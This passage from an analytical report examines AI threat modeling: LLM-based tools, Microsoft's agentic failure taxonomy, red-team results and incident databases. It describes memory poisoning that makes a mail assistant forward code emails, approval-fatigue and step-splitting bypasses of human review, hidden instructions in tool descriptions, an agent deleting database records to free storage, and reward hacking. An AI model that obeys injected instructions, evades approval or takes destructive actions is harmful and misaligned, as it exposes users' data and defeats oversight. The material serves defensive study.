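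Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that important details can get lost if the tool retrieves too much text, and that text beyond the model's input limit may be cut off. They also cite evidence that retrieval favors text written by other language models. If a team gives the tool an earlier machine-written threat model, the new one might therefore repeat its omissions.

The choice of catalog matters too. In an early trial, Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application and a vague request for a threat model. The model's reply included questions about whether to analyze the whole system or one component, and whether to follow OWASP's list or ATLAS. In the finished tool, the developers largely choose the catalog when they fill the database.

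Other tools arrange the steps differently. In *ASTRIDE*, three vision models each propose threats from an image of the diagram, and a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, merges their proposals into one list. A simpler tool, which xvnpw describes in *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, is little more than a long prompt that describes the model as specializing in "STRIDE per element methodology for any system" and guides it through the steps.

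### Seventy planted vulnerabilities

Adamov and colleagues compared ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies a fixed library of rules to a data flow diagram. They used two deliberately vulnerable applications, AzureGoat (cloud) and VulnBank (banking). Ten of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities are in an AI customer support feature. For VulnBank, the researchers first gave ThreMoLIA only the data flow diagram, then added documentation in two steps.

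| Application | Input to ThreMoLIA | Found by ThreMoLIA | Found by Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Diagrams and description | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | Data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank | Some documentation added | 54 of 63 | |
| VulnBank | More documentation added | 52 of 63 | |
| VulnBank | Results of the last two combined | 58 of 63 | |

In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. Without combining any results, ThreMoLIA would still have covered 61.

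Microsoft's tool missed all 10 AI vulnerabilities, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all 10. This is weaker evidence for language models than it seems, because ThreMoLIA can look up AI attacks in ATLAS and OWASP's lists, while Microsoft's tool can report only what its library contains. The experiment did not test GPT-5 without the catalogs, or Microsoft's tool with AI attacks added to its rules, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

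However, the AI vulnerabilities account for only 10 of ThreMoLIA's lead of 26. Of the other 60 vulnerabilities, it found 55 and Microsoft's rule-based tool found 39. In AzureGoat, Microsoft's tool missed three common types of web vulnerability, including cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another user's browser. A program that applies every rule in its library can still miss a lot, so GPT-5 probably contributed more than thoroughness.

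The 93% warrants caution because Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and because an expert decided which threats matched which vulnerabilities. The expert accepted a threat if it described either the vulnerability or a condition that made it exploitable.

The most important reason is that the score ignores false positives. ThreMoLIA's checking pass removed threats flagged as hallucinated, and the researchers counted the remaining unmatched threats as valid if they fitted the chosen framework. They plan to report precision separately.

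Comparing repeated runs of a model can make a team overestimate how much it has found. The two sets of results had 54 and 52 vulnerabilities and together covered 58 of the 63, so 48 must have been in both. From these numbers, capture-recapture estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. A team that didn't know the true total would conclude that it had found practically everything, when it had missed 5. The second run found a few vulnerabilities that the first had missed, but both tended to miss the same ones, as two analysts who took the same course might.

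### A much worse verdict

Mollaeefar and colleagues compared 56 threat models from six LLM-based tools with the work of human novices and experts on two applications that use biometric authentication. The generated threats were somewhat similar to those that people had written, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had found.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain this:

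| | Adamov and colleagues | Mollaeefar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Planted vulnerabilities | Four baselines from novices and experts |
| Systems | A cloud application and a bank | Two systems with biometric authentication |
| Tools | One, running on GPT-5 | Six, running on various models |
| Matching | One expert's judgment | Sentence transformers |

The models probably account for some of the gap. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that a model's reasoning ability and how the tool prompted it mattered about equally, so a newer model with a good prompt should score higher on both tests.

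The matching could have raised or lowered the scores. An expert can recognize the same threat in two very different sentences, but can also accept a vague entry as a match. A sentence transformer may fail to match a correct threat because of its wording.

The list of threats that the tools are judged against seems likely to matter most. People who build a vulnerable application for training choose flaws that students ought to know, which textbooks, websites and therefore language models cover best. An expert analyzing a biometric login may instead list threats that depend on how that system stores a face or a fingerprint. If so, both verdicts could be right, because the tools would be good at recognizing well-documented flaws and poor at working out the less obvious consequences of a specific design. Testing ThreMoLIA against the four human baselines would help settle this.

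### One set of answers, five yardsticks

A language model's threat modeling score can change a lot when only the scoring method changes, as an experiment on cloud systems shows. For *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) built 100 systems for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and had pairs of security engineers write a threat model for each. The dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. The researchers gave six language models the code that sets up each system, with or without code for drawing its diagram, and with or without three worked examples.

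They then calculated recall separately for several kinds of label in the engineers' threat models. These included STRIDE categories, the general OWASP Top 10 for web applications, techniques from ATT&CK (MITRE's catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems), and codes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE, a list of types of software flaw). The table shows the results for three of the language models when they had both the diagram code and the examples.

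| What the model had to match | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 98.7% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| OWASP Top 10 | 90.0% | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| AWS services affected | 56.0% | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| ATT&CK techniques | 49.9% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| CWE codes | 39.1% | 32.0% | 27.9% |

GPT-4.1 therefore scores almost perfectly on one measure but misses most of what the engineers found on another. The 98.7% is not evidence that the model found nearly all the threats, because STRIDE has only six categories and a model that mentions all of them will rarely miss one. The AWS row is more worrying for a team that wants to fix something, because GPT-4.1 named only 56% of the affected services. Some of the low scores may be unfair, since a model can describe a flaw correctly but give it a closely related code.

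The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. When the models had the examples but no diagram code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text was the closest in meaning to the engineers' threat models, with a similarity of 0.825 compared with 0.799 for GPT-4.1. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 41% of the ATT&CK techniques, while GPT-4.1 matched 50%.

More context usually improved the larger models' results a little, but it could make a small model's results much worse. When given the diagram code, Claude 3.5 Haiku matched 58% of the STRIDE categories without examples and 20% with them.

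Similarity to an expert's text is also a weak measure because a tool that generates many threats is likely to produce a few that resemble any given expert threat. Grofsky (2025) compared 243 threats from 15 published case studies with more than 8,000 generated by a tool called AegisShield, over 30 for every expert threat, and found them similar in meaning. That similarity is little evidence of how useful a single generated list would be. Grofsky also reports that the tool linked 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques, but this does not show that it found the techniques an expert would have listed, which the best model in the AWS experiment did only half the time.

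### Sorting threats into categories

Some studies test only whether a model can classify a threat it is given. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five models the names of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. The best model had an accuracy of 72%.

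The models averaged 63% without examples or internet access, and 71% with both. These scores are modest, because a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61%. The test required 36 yes-or-no answers, one for each combination of six threats and six categories, and the correct answer was "no" for 22 of them.

Some of the models' errors are debatable. One threat was an attacker impersonating a part of the network that handles users' connections. All the models classified this as spoofing, but the reference answer was only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models classified the threat from the network's point of view instead of the user's, and acknowledge that their reference classification may not be the only correct one.

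Some of the improvement from examples also came from one easy threat among the six, which was nearly the same as one of the four examples and had the same correct answer. Every model classified that threat perfectly when given the examples but no internet access.

More importantly, the models tended to identify only a threat's first consequence. Nearly all of them classified eavesdropping only as information disclosure, although an attacker who records traffic can sometimes replay it to impersonate someone or alter data. In an AI agent, harm often arises several steps after the first event. For example, a false note in the mail assistant's memory does no harm until the agent pays an invoice a week later.

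In a follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight small open Llama models on the same six threats. Some of the models had extra training on telecom or security texts. The best accuracy among setups that gave a usable answer for every threat was again 72%. One model reached 83%, but two thirds of its answers were unusable and did not count toward the score. Specialized models did not consistently do better than general ones, perhaps because the task requires reasoning about consequences more than vocabulary.

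The researchers also ran each setup ten times with some randomness and counted a category only if it appeared in at least half of the runs. The larger models, with 8 billion parameters, gave fairly stable answers, while the smaller ones often chose different categories from run to run. In one setup, 70% of a small model's answers were unusable. Unusable answers were blank, contained computer code, or gave an explanation that contradicted the chosen category. None of the models ever expressed uncertainty.

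One of the smallest models answered "yes" in 29 of the 30 cases where it gave a usable answer, which gave it a recall of 100% but an accuracy of only 47%. GPT-5 is far more capable, but this example shows why coverage is hard to interpret when false positives aren't reported.

Neither study shows whether a model can find threats, because the researchers supplied the threats. Better classification also might not help much. For example, people disagree about which STRIDE category prompt injection belongs to, but a team can defend against it whichever category they choose.

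### People who check the list

Companies might accept a long list of threats with many false entries if a person can quickly remove them. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) tested something close to this in a pilot experiment, reported in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. They gave 41 master's students 20 threats to two systems, 10 realistic and 10 bogus, and asked them to pick out the realistic ones. Some students had a data flow diagram, some could ask ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5 Turbo), some had both, and some had only the written description.

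| Extra material | Realistic threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 |

ChatGPT led students to accept more threats, both realistic and bogus. Students with ChatGPT alone accepted two more realistic threats and between one and two more bogus ones than students with no extra material, which could be worthwhile if missing a threat would cause serious harm. Students with both the diagram and ChatGPT accepted nearly as many bogus threats as realistic ones, so their checking had almost no value.

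All 21 students who could use ChatGPT took the first advice it gave. Only two of them had hands-on security experience, so professionals might be more skeptical. The exact numbers are unreliable because the groups had about ten students each and GPT-3.5 is an old model. A newer model would give better advice, but people may trust it more. Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners.

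The diagram didn't help, which is surprising because structured threat modeling depends so heavily on diagrams. A written description may be enough for judging finished threats, which is what the students were doing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite later work by Mbaka and colleagues in which descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

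Reviewers also have to deal with true but useless entries. Verreydt and colleagues give examples from a facial recognition system. ChatGPT warned that attackers might repeatedly try different inputs and recommended locking them out after too many failures, which is standard advice for any login. STRIDE-GPT, a tool built for threat modeling, listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a countermeasure.

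Yet language models can also describe threats much more specifically than older tools, which gives developers something to act on. Where a traditional tool would write "User can be spoofed," one language model described an attacker holding up a good photograph or video of the user. In another case, STRIDE-GPT explained that the numbers representing a face are worth protecting, even though they are not an image, because an attacker might use them to identify the person.

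### Shostack's criticism

Shostack doubts that chatbots will soon be good at threat modeling. The main objections, made in *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, are that language models sound confident whether or not they are right and that their output is tedious to read. A bored reader who takes confidence for competence is unlikely to notice mistakes. Mbaka and Tuma's experiment fits this worry well, since every student with access to ChatGPT took its first answer.

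Shostack also points out that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's output, so a person who types a request into a chatbot may accidentally get a worse threat model. Pourhanifeh and colleagues found that even spacing and line breaks could affect the output of small models. A company can reduce the problem by using a fixed set of prompts and testing them regularly. But building good tests takes a lot of work, as the 2,500 hours spent on the AWS dataset suggest.

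A further objection is that exams for people may not work for models. They work for people because those who misunderstand a subject tend to make predictable mistakes, but a model might answer the questions correctly and still fail in ways that no person would. Shostack thinks this applies to threat modeling but admits not knowing what should follow from it.

Shostack's May 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, examines a sample from a newer language model. A technology website had asked Claude to audit some code and provide a threat model. The answer began with a list of assets that mixed things an attacker might want, such as the user database, with methods of attack and their results. Shostack called it a bad threat model that was "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert."

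This is one answer to one prompt, which asked for a review of weaknesses in code, not an analysis based on the four questions. Claude did find hardcoded passwords, a way to inject database commands and several other serious flaws. Shostack mostly objects to how the threat model was organized. The organization matters to a team that wants to know what else could go wrong, but a developer who fixed the listed flaws would still have safer code.

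The best argument for the tools is that many organizations would otherwise do no threat modeling. Grofsky developed AegisShield for small organizations without security specialists, and cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders were confident that their threat modeling covered most of their applications. Shostack largely agrees, writing that a language model might improve security compared with no threat modeling or untrained analysts. Shostack also speaks favorably of several commercial products, including two from IriusRisk, and discloses being on that company's advisory board.

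The results on the planted vulnerabilities are harder to reconcile with the prediction that chatbots will stay inaccurate. But ThreMoLIA has curated catalogs, fixed prompts and a checking pass, which a plain chatbot lacks. Shostack allowed that such additions might "dramatically" improve reliability, but doubted that this would be enough. How reliable the list needs to be depends on how it is used. A specialist can use a list with 93% coverage and many irrelevant entries as a reminder, but a team that can't tell which entries are relevant may spend its time on the wrong defenses.

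### Which misses automation repairs

Automation should be most useful for reducing omissions. The mail assistant's diagram gives 49 element-category pairs, and a program can go through all of them the same way on every run, including the repudiation checks that people find confusing. It can also repeat the analysis whenever the design changes. ThreMoLIA is intended to do this automatically, producing a new threat model whenever a component is added to the system.

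Unlike rule-based tools, a language model can also help when an analyst looks at "agent, elevation of privilege" and can't think of a realistic attack, as sometimes happened to the professionals at the truck maker with their own system. A model trained on descriptions of thousands of attacks can suggest several. This probably explains much of ThreMoLIA's lead on ordinary web vulnerabilities.

The tool can still have blind spots, because its catalogs and prompts define what it treats as a threat. For example, the prompt for the final step of *ASTRIDE* names four threats specific to agents: prompt injection, context poisoning, reasoning subversion and unsafe tool invocation. The tool's developers trained its image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams labeled with threats. If the labels contain only attacks, the models will learn to report only attacks. Nothing in this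 process would lead the tool to flag a failure that involves no attacker, such as an agent deleting all the email in an inbox because its user asked for an empty inbox.

The checking pass could make this worse. If GPT-5 listed the emptied inbox unprompted, a checker that keeps only threats fitting STRIDE might remove it, because it involves no attacker and no violated permission. The better the checker is at enforcing the framework, the more reliably it would remove failures the framework doesn't cover. Using the same model to write and check the list has a related weakness, since a model that omitted a failure is unlikely to detect the omission.

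Still, this kind of blind spot may be easier to fix in a language model than in a rule-based tool, because language models are trained on text about reward hacking and sycophancy as well as stolen passwords. A developer could add one instruction, such as "list ways the agent could follow its instructions and still harm the user," instead of writing a new library of rules. But someone has to know that the instruction is needed, and an analyst who uses a tool with "STRIDE" in its name may never see the prompt.

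A tool could also run a hazard analysis instead of a threat model. A program could easily generate STPA's 20 questions about the mail assistant's commands, but it is harder to think of the circumstances in which an ordinary command does harm. Language models may be good at this because it requires imagining many plausible everyday situations. They would be less helpful in deciding which losses matter or whether the analysis should include the model's training, because those decisions depend on what the people responsible for the system care about and can control.

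None of the experiments described here tested whether a tool can find goal-level failures. The planted vulnerabilities were security flaws, the 5G threats were attacks, and the labels in the AWS experiment came from security frameworks. A tool could get a perfect score in any of these experiments and still miss every failure that has no attacker.

Researchers could test this by planting faulty objectives, much as Adamov and colleagues planted vulnerabilities to test for security flaws. The reward hacking experiments by Hu and colleagues include a suitable case, a code-testing program with three known loopholes. Researchers could give a tool a description of that program and of how the coding model earns its reward, then count how many of the loopholes the tool lists. They should include descriptions of sound test programs too, to see how often the tool reports loopholes that aren't there.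 They could also compare an ordinary STRIDE prompt with one that asks how the coding model could earn its reward without doing the work. This would show whether the tool misses loopholes because of the language model or only because of its instructions.

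## Threat lists checked against later attacks

Comparing a threat list with later attacks is a fairer test than most of the measures used so far, because the analysts wrote the list without hindsight. Researchers have rarely followed a list long enough to do this. One group did so for a city's ordinary computer network, and Microsoft has partly done so for AI agents.

### New York City's cyber command

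In 2017, New York City Cyber Command had 67 employees and defended the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 staff. It relied mainly on vendors' products and official standards. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues describe teaching threat modeling to 25 of these employees and then checking the agency's records 120 days later. The participants averaged almost 15 years of experience in IT and security, but none had ever applied a threat modeling method.

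They learned Center of Gravity, a method that originated in military strategy. For the mail assistant, it would go roughly like this:

1. State the long-term objective, which is that the user answers important mail on time.
2. List the assets that support the objective and choose the one that all the others depend on, probably the mailbox.
3. Work out what that asset does and what it needs. The mailbox shows the user new messages, so it needs them to stay in place until the user reads them.
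4. Consider what would stop each of these needs from being met. For example, something could remove messages too early.
5. List who or what could take advantage of that weakness, such as an intruder with the password.
6. Plan defenses.

The fourth step doesn't mention an attacker, and analysts are supposed to consider accidents too, so it is better than STRIDE's element table at prompting them to find failures such as an agent emptying an inbox.

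Each participant attended a one-hour class, then applied the method to their own job in an individual session. They took about 37 minutes on average to produce a defense plan. Of the 18 technicians, 16 considered a security tool such as a firewall central, while four of six support staff chose something like funding or working relationships.

The 25 plans contained 147 defensive measures. Participants considered about a third of these new, another third improvements to existing defenses, and the rest already in place. Two of the agency's leaders judged 23 of the 25 threat descriptions accurate, but they counted a rating of "somewhat likely" as accurate.

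The agency adopted measures in eight areas, and the researchers obtained records for three of them.

| Weakness the staff identified | Measure | Result within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected accounts | Multi-factor login for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| Parts of the network with little monitoring | 1,331 new sensors | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
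| Flaws that automated scanners miss | A 24-hour trial with 17 outside security researchers | Revealed three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

Only the first row closely resembles a successful prediction. The staff said accounts needed better protection, and someone abroad then tried to take over seven of them. In five cases the attacker failed at the new login step, which suggests they already had the password. An ordinary password lockout stopped the other two attempts.

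The 541 intrusion attempts are weaker evidence of foresight, although the number is more impressive. A sensor can detect attacks that nobody listed, so this result shows that the staff were right about where monitoring was poor, not that they anticipated the attacks. Similarly, the outside researchers found three flaws that the staff had not known about.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from threat modeling. Experienced staff might have proposed multi-factor login if someone had given them two hours to suggest improvements. The agency might have installed some of the sensors anyway. A comparison group with the same time but no method would have helped separate these explanations. The agency's lead sensor engineer said all 541 events could have led to successful attacks or outages, but nobody knows how many would have.

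Recall is also unknown, because Stevens and colleagues took their records only from defenses the participants had proposed. The study would not have counted a successful attack by a route nobody had considered.

The participants also listed failures that involved no attacker. Six worried that a typing mistake in a configuration script could disrupt several systems, and others mentioned power cuts and untested recovery plans. The agency now requires a second person to review changes to its network access rules. But all three measures in the table concern attacks, so the researchers did not test the predictions about accidents.

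The strongest result may be that the agency acted on the plans. It already followed the applicable security standards, but that part of its network had no multi-factor login. The researchers acknowledge that many of the measures were straightforward. Threat modeling may have helped more by getting people to install well-known defenses than by revealing unknown threats.

### Microsoft's forecast for AI agents

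In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, which lists 27 ways that AI agents can fail. Bryan, Severi and colleagues report that the team interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across the company, reviewed designs and attacked existing systems. They class 16 of the failures as security problems and 11 as safety problems.

In 13 of the list's 27 entries, the sample scenario has no attacker. In one of these, an agent has to add new records to a database and, when storage runs low, deletes all the existing ones to make room. This scenario is very similar to the mail assistant emptying an inbox, and it specifies the component, the cause and the consequence.

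The team had already tried some of the attacks on the list, so it was only partly a forecast. Bryan and colleagues built a mail assistant with a memory, running on GPT-4o. They sent it a message with an instruction to forward future mail about the company's code to an outside address, and the assistant saved the instruction. The attack then succeeded for four of ten later messages about code. It failed for the other six because the assistant didn't check its memory before replying. When the researchers told it to check its memory every time, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%.

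Microsoft revised the list in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking. It reports that a year of red teaming "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures the team had not anticipated.

| Comparison | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| In the 2025 list and frequent in the red team's tests | Bypassing human approval, prompt injection through outside content, memory poisoning |
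| In the 2025 list but not named in the published findings | The other 24, including malicious agents joining a system, hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions |
| Added in 2026 | Seven, including visual attacks on agents that use a screen |

The announcement doesn't identify the falsified predictions, so readers can't treat the second row as a list of them. It is also unclear what would falsify an entry. Red teaming could disprove a prediction that an attack will be common, but not a prediction that it is possible.

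The red team's most consistent success was bypassing human approval. The 2025 list had quite precisely described one of its techniques, which was to flood users with requests until they approved one out of fatigue. The testers also manipulated agents that decide when to ask for approval, and they divided harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to review. In several tests, a single outside input led to serious results, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent.

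One of the safety entries also helped anticipate an attack. It describes an agent that asks for permission to send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains. Bryan and colleagues presented this as a failure to inform the user, with no attacker involved. Microsoft now recommends basing approval requests on the action the agent is about to take rather than the agent's description of it, because a misleading description can hide a harmful action.

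The three confirmed predictions were relatively safe because they described failures already known from other AI systems, which the 2025 list called "existing". The list also included "novel" failures that only agents can have. Six of these were security failures, such as an attacker adding ten agents to a system that decides by consensus so that they outvote the rest. None of the six appears in the published findings, although some of the 2026 additions develop ideas from them.

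Three of the five failure modes named in the findings were in the 2025 list, a recall of 60%. Recall is 80% if session context contamination, one of the other two, counts as a form of memory poisoning. Neither figure is reliable, because Microsoft wrote the list, ran the tests and decided which findings to publish. It describes frequencies only in words such as "very high" and doesn't say how many systems it tested. Its team may also have used the first version of the list to plan tests, as Microsoft now advises other red teams to do with the new categories.

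### New technology and finer divisions

Some of the seven additions describe technology that few people used in April 2025, while others split an old entry into more specific ones. The last column is a judgment, and some additions partly fit both.

| Addition | Closest entry in 2025 | Main reason for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise: a plugin or tool description contains hostile instructions | Tool compromise | New technology |
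| Plugin abuse: a malicious server exploits the way agents connect to tools | Tool compromise | New technology |
| Visual attack: an image or screen contains instructions for the agent | Prompt injection through outside content | New technology |
| Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Agent compromise | Finer division |
| Trust escalation: one agent claims permissions that another doesn't check | Agent impersonation | Finer division |
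| Session context contamination: text early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning | Finer division |
| Capability disclosure: the agent reveals its tools or approval rules | None | Known weakness that agents make more serious |

The technology changed quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, appeared in January 2026. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords and access keys. Its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Meanwhile, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools, and related software had 99 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 2025.

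By April 2025, Bryan and colleagues had warned that an attacker could use a compromised tool to give an agent new instructions, though nobody could have been expected to name OpenClaw then. The 2026 entry adds that the attacker doesn't have to change any code, because agents also read the descriptions of their tools. This is useful for a team that checks a plugin's code but not its description.

Visual attacks are harder to classify. An agent that operates a computer through its screen may read text too small for a person to notice, or detect a button outside the visible area. Microsoft says such attacks have "no meaningful precedent" in the first version. That seems a little harsh, because the 2025 list warned that instructions in any data source could redirect an agent, and the accompanying advice included limiting which parts of a screen an agent can use. Still, an analyst who read that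 warning probably wouldn't have thought to test for tiny text.

Capability disclosure is the clearest omission. The attack needs no new technology. The testers often only had to ask the agent how it worked, and many of their most serious attacks depended on the answers. Bryan and colleagues had deliberately left out weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, unless being part of an agent added something new. A chatbot that reveals its instructions mostly embarrasses its developer, but an agent that does so can show an attacker which tools it has and which actions need approval. OWASP's list for language models includes a related weakness, system prompt leakage.

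The 2025 list anticipated between none and six of the seven additions, depending on how strictly matches are scored. Much of that range comes from broad entries such as "agent compromise," which covers any agent that receives new instructions from an attacker. That entry fits goal hijacking, visual attacks and several other additions, but it gives a tester little idea of what to try. Splitting it into narrower entries can prevent omissions, although it doesn't reveal a new kind of harm.

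### Unintended goals and red teams

All seven additions describe weaknesses as an attacker would exploit them. Microsoft uses "goal hijacking," for example, only when someone redirects the agent with hostile instructions. The term could easily be misread as covering any agent that pursues the wrong objective, but it doesn't cover the mail assistant that empties an inbox at its user's request, or coding models that cheat on tests.

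Microsoft's definition of session context contamination is similarly narrow and covers only an adversary introducing misleading data early in a session. The drifting note about Tuesday's meeting causes harm in much the same way, since each later step relies on an earlier mistake, but no adversary introduced that mistake.

None of the 13 failures in the 2025 list whose scenarios had no attacker appears in the published findings. This is very weak evidence against those predictions. The database agent would delete old entries only if someone gave it ordinary work and left it running until storage was nearly full, which a red team is unlikely to do. Testing the prediction would require many long runs of routine work and then checking for unintended damage.

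A year of red teaming can therefore make a threat list much better at predicting attacks without improving its coverage of unintended goals. It may even draw attention away from those goals, because a team that bases its tests on the seven additions will spend more of its time on attacks.

Cisco's revision, *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, gives more attention to the agent's own behavior. It advises developers to use the "Agentic Autonomy Failures" class as a checklist for design and testing. The suggested controls include fixed stopping conditions and an independent check of the outcome. Both could catch the database agent whether or not anyone had attacked it.

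Microsoft has also become more concerned about such behavior since June. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) cites "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" as evidence that once-hypothetical risks have become concrete.

### Testing older versions of ATLAS and OWASP's lists

Older versions of public catalogs could provide further tests. MITRE ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft created in 2020 with MITRE and 11 other organizations, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Researchers could count how many later attacks match a technique in the 2020 matrix.

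The current version of ATLAS would not work for this check, because it includes techniques that people learned about from the attacks themselves. Using ATLAS's own case studies to score its techniques would also be partly circular. The attacks should come from a separate source, and the scorers should not know which version of the catalog they have.

The same approach could work for OWASP's lists, but a new heading in a later edition can mean that attackers invented something, that an old risk became more common, or that the editors divided or renamed an entry. Researchers would have to read the definitions to tell these cases apart, as with Microsoft's seven additions.

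Reported attacks can also be a poor guide to where the next ones will occur. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset associated with ATLAS. About 54% targeted the model, 35% the data and only 11% the deployed system. But Microsoft's red team succeeded mostly by attacking deployed agents through outside content, memory and approval requests. The categories may not match exactly, but an analyst who set priorities from those 500 attacks could have given too little attention to the parts of an agent that the red team found easiest to exploit.

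## Recorded AI incidents set against the methods

Red-team findings and attack datasets contain little about failures that have no attacker. Incident databases cover such failures too, but they depend on what journalists report and what volunteers submit.

### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a public archive built largely from news reports. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Krawczyk and colleagues put its size at 1,366 incidents in March 2026, with about four reports each. By the end of July, its incident numbering had reached 1,618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 additions for May through July 2026, up from Atherton's count of 108 for November 2025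 through January 2026.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the database and uses a language model to label each one by cause, type of risk and severity, based on the database's reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total as 1,600 incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far longer, with about 18,935 entries around November 10, 2026, and about 19,051 a few days later. The list is compiled by software from the news and includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The entries for November 10 include a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts, and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Nobody would expect the threat model of a particular system to predict lobbying, so a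 researcher would have to filter this list heavily before using it to test the methods.

### How many incidents involve an attacker

The AI Incident Database publishes the MIT labels for 988 of its incidents. The language model classed 560 of them (57%) as unintentional, 416 (42%) as intentional and 12 as neither. About half of the incidents in the tracker's larger set are intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*. The initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that this share has risen every year, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents.

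An intentional incident is usually not an attack on an AI system, however. The labels for type of risk make this clearer.

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| All others | 40 | 4% |

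The first row covers incidents in which someone uses a working AI system to harm other people, for example by cloning a voice for a scam. Fraud and similar manipulation make up 193 of the 283 incidents. Attacks on AI systems themselves fall under privacy and security, a category that also includes leaks with no attacker. So the attacks that STRIDE and ATLAS cover best probably make up less than 8% of these incidents.

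Goal-level failures seem even rarer. The language model labeled 253 of the 261 system failures as a lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for everything else in the category, including AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. I wouldn't read much into this number, because most of the 988 incidents happened before AI agents were common, and news stories rarely explain why a system misbehaved. If the mail assistant deleted its user's unread messages, a reporter would probably describe a malfunction, and the language model would label it as one.

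Agents still account for a small share of recorded incidents. In the batch for May through July 2026, Atherton places 11 of 148 incidents in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of the 11 are attacks on AI systems, including an instruction hidden in a petition to a Brazilian labor court. In at least three others, people used AI to attack others, and at least three had no attacker.

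### What the record leaves out

At least 15 of those 148 incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked media around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Other countries may have just as many incidents that nobody has looked for.

Press coverage also filters what incident records contain. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three repositories, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and represented each entry by a single media article. An article can describe what happened to the victim without identifying which component failed, which threat modelers need to know.

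Near misses are mostly absent from AI incident records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so companies' own monitoring has gaps too.

Outsiders also rarely learn what happens inside AI companies. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker occurred before deployment. Yet The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

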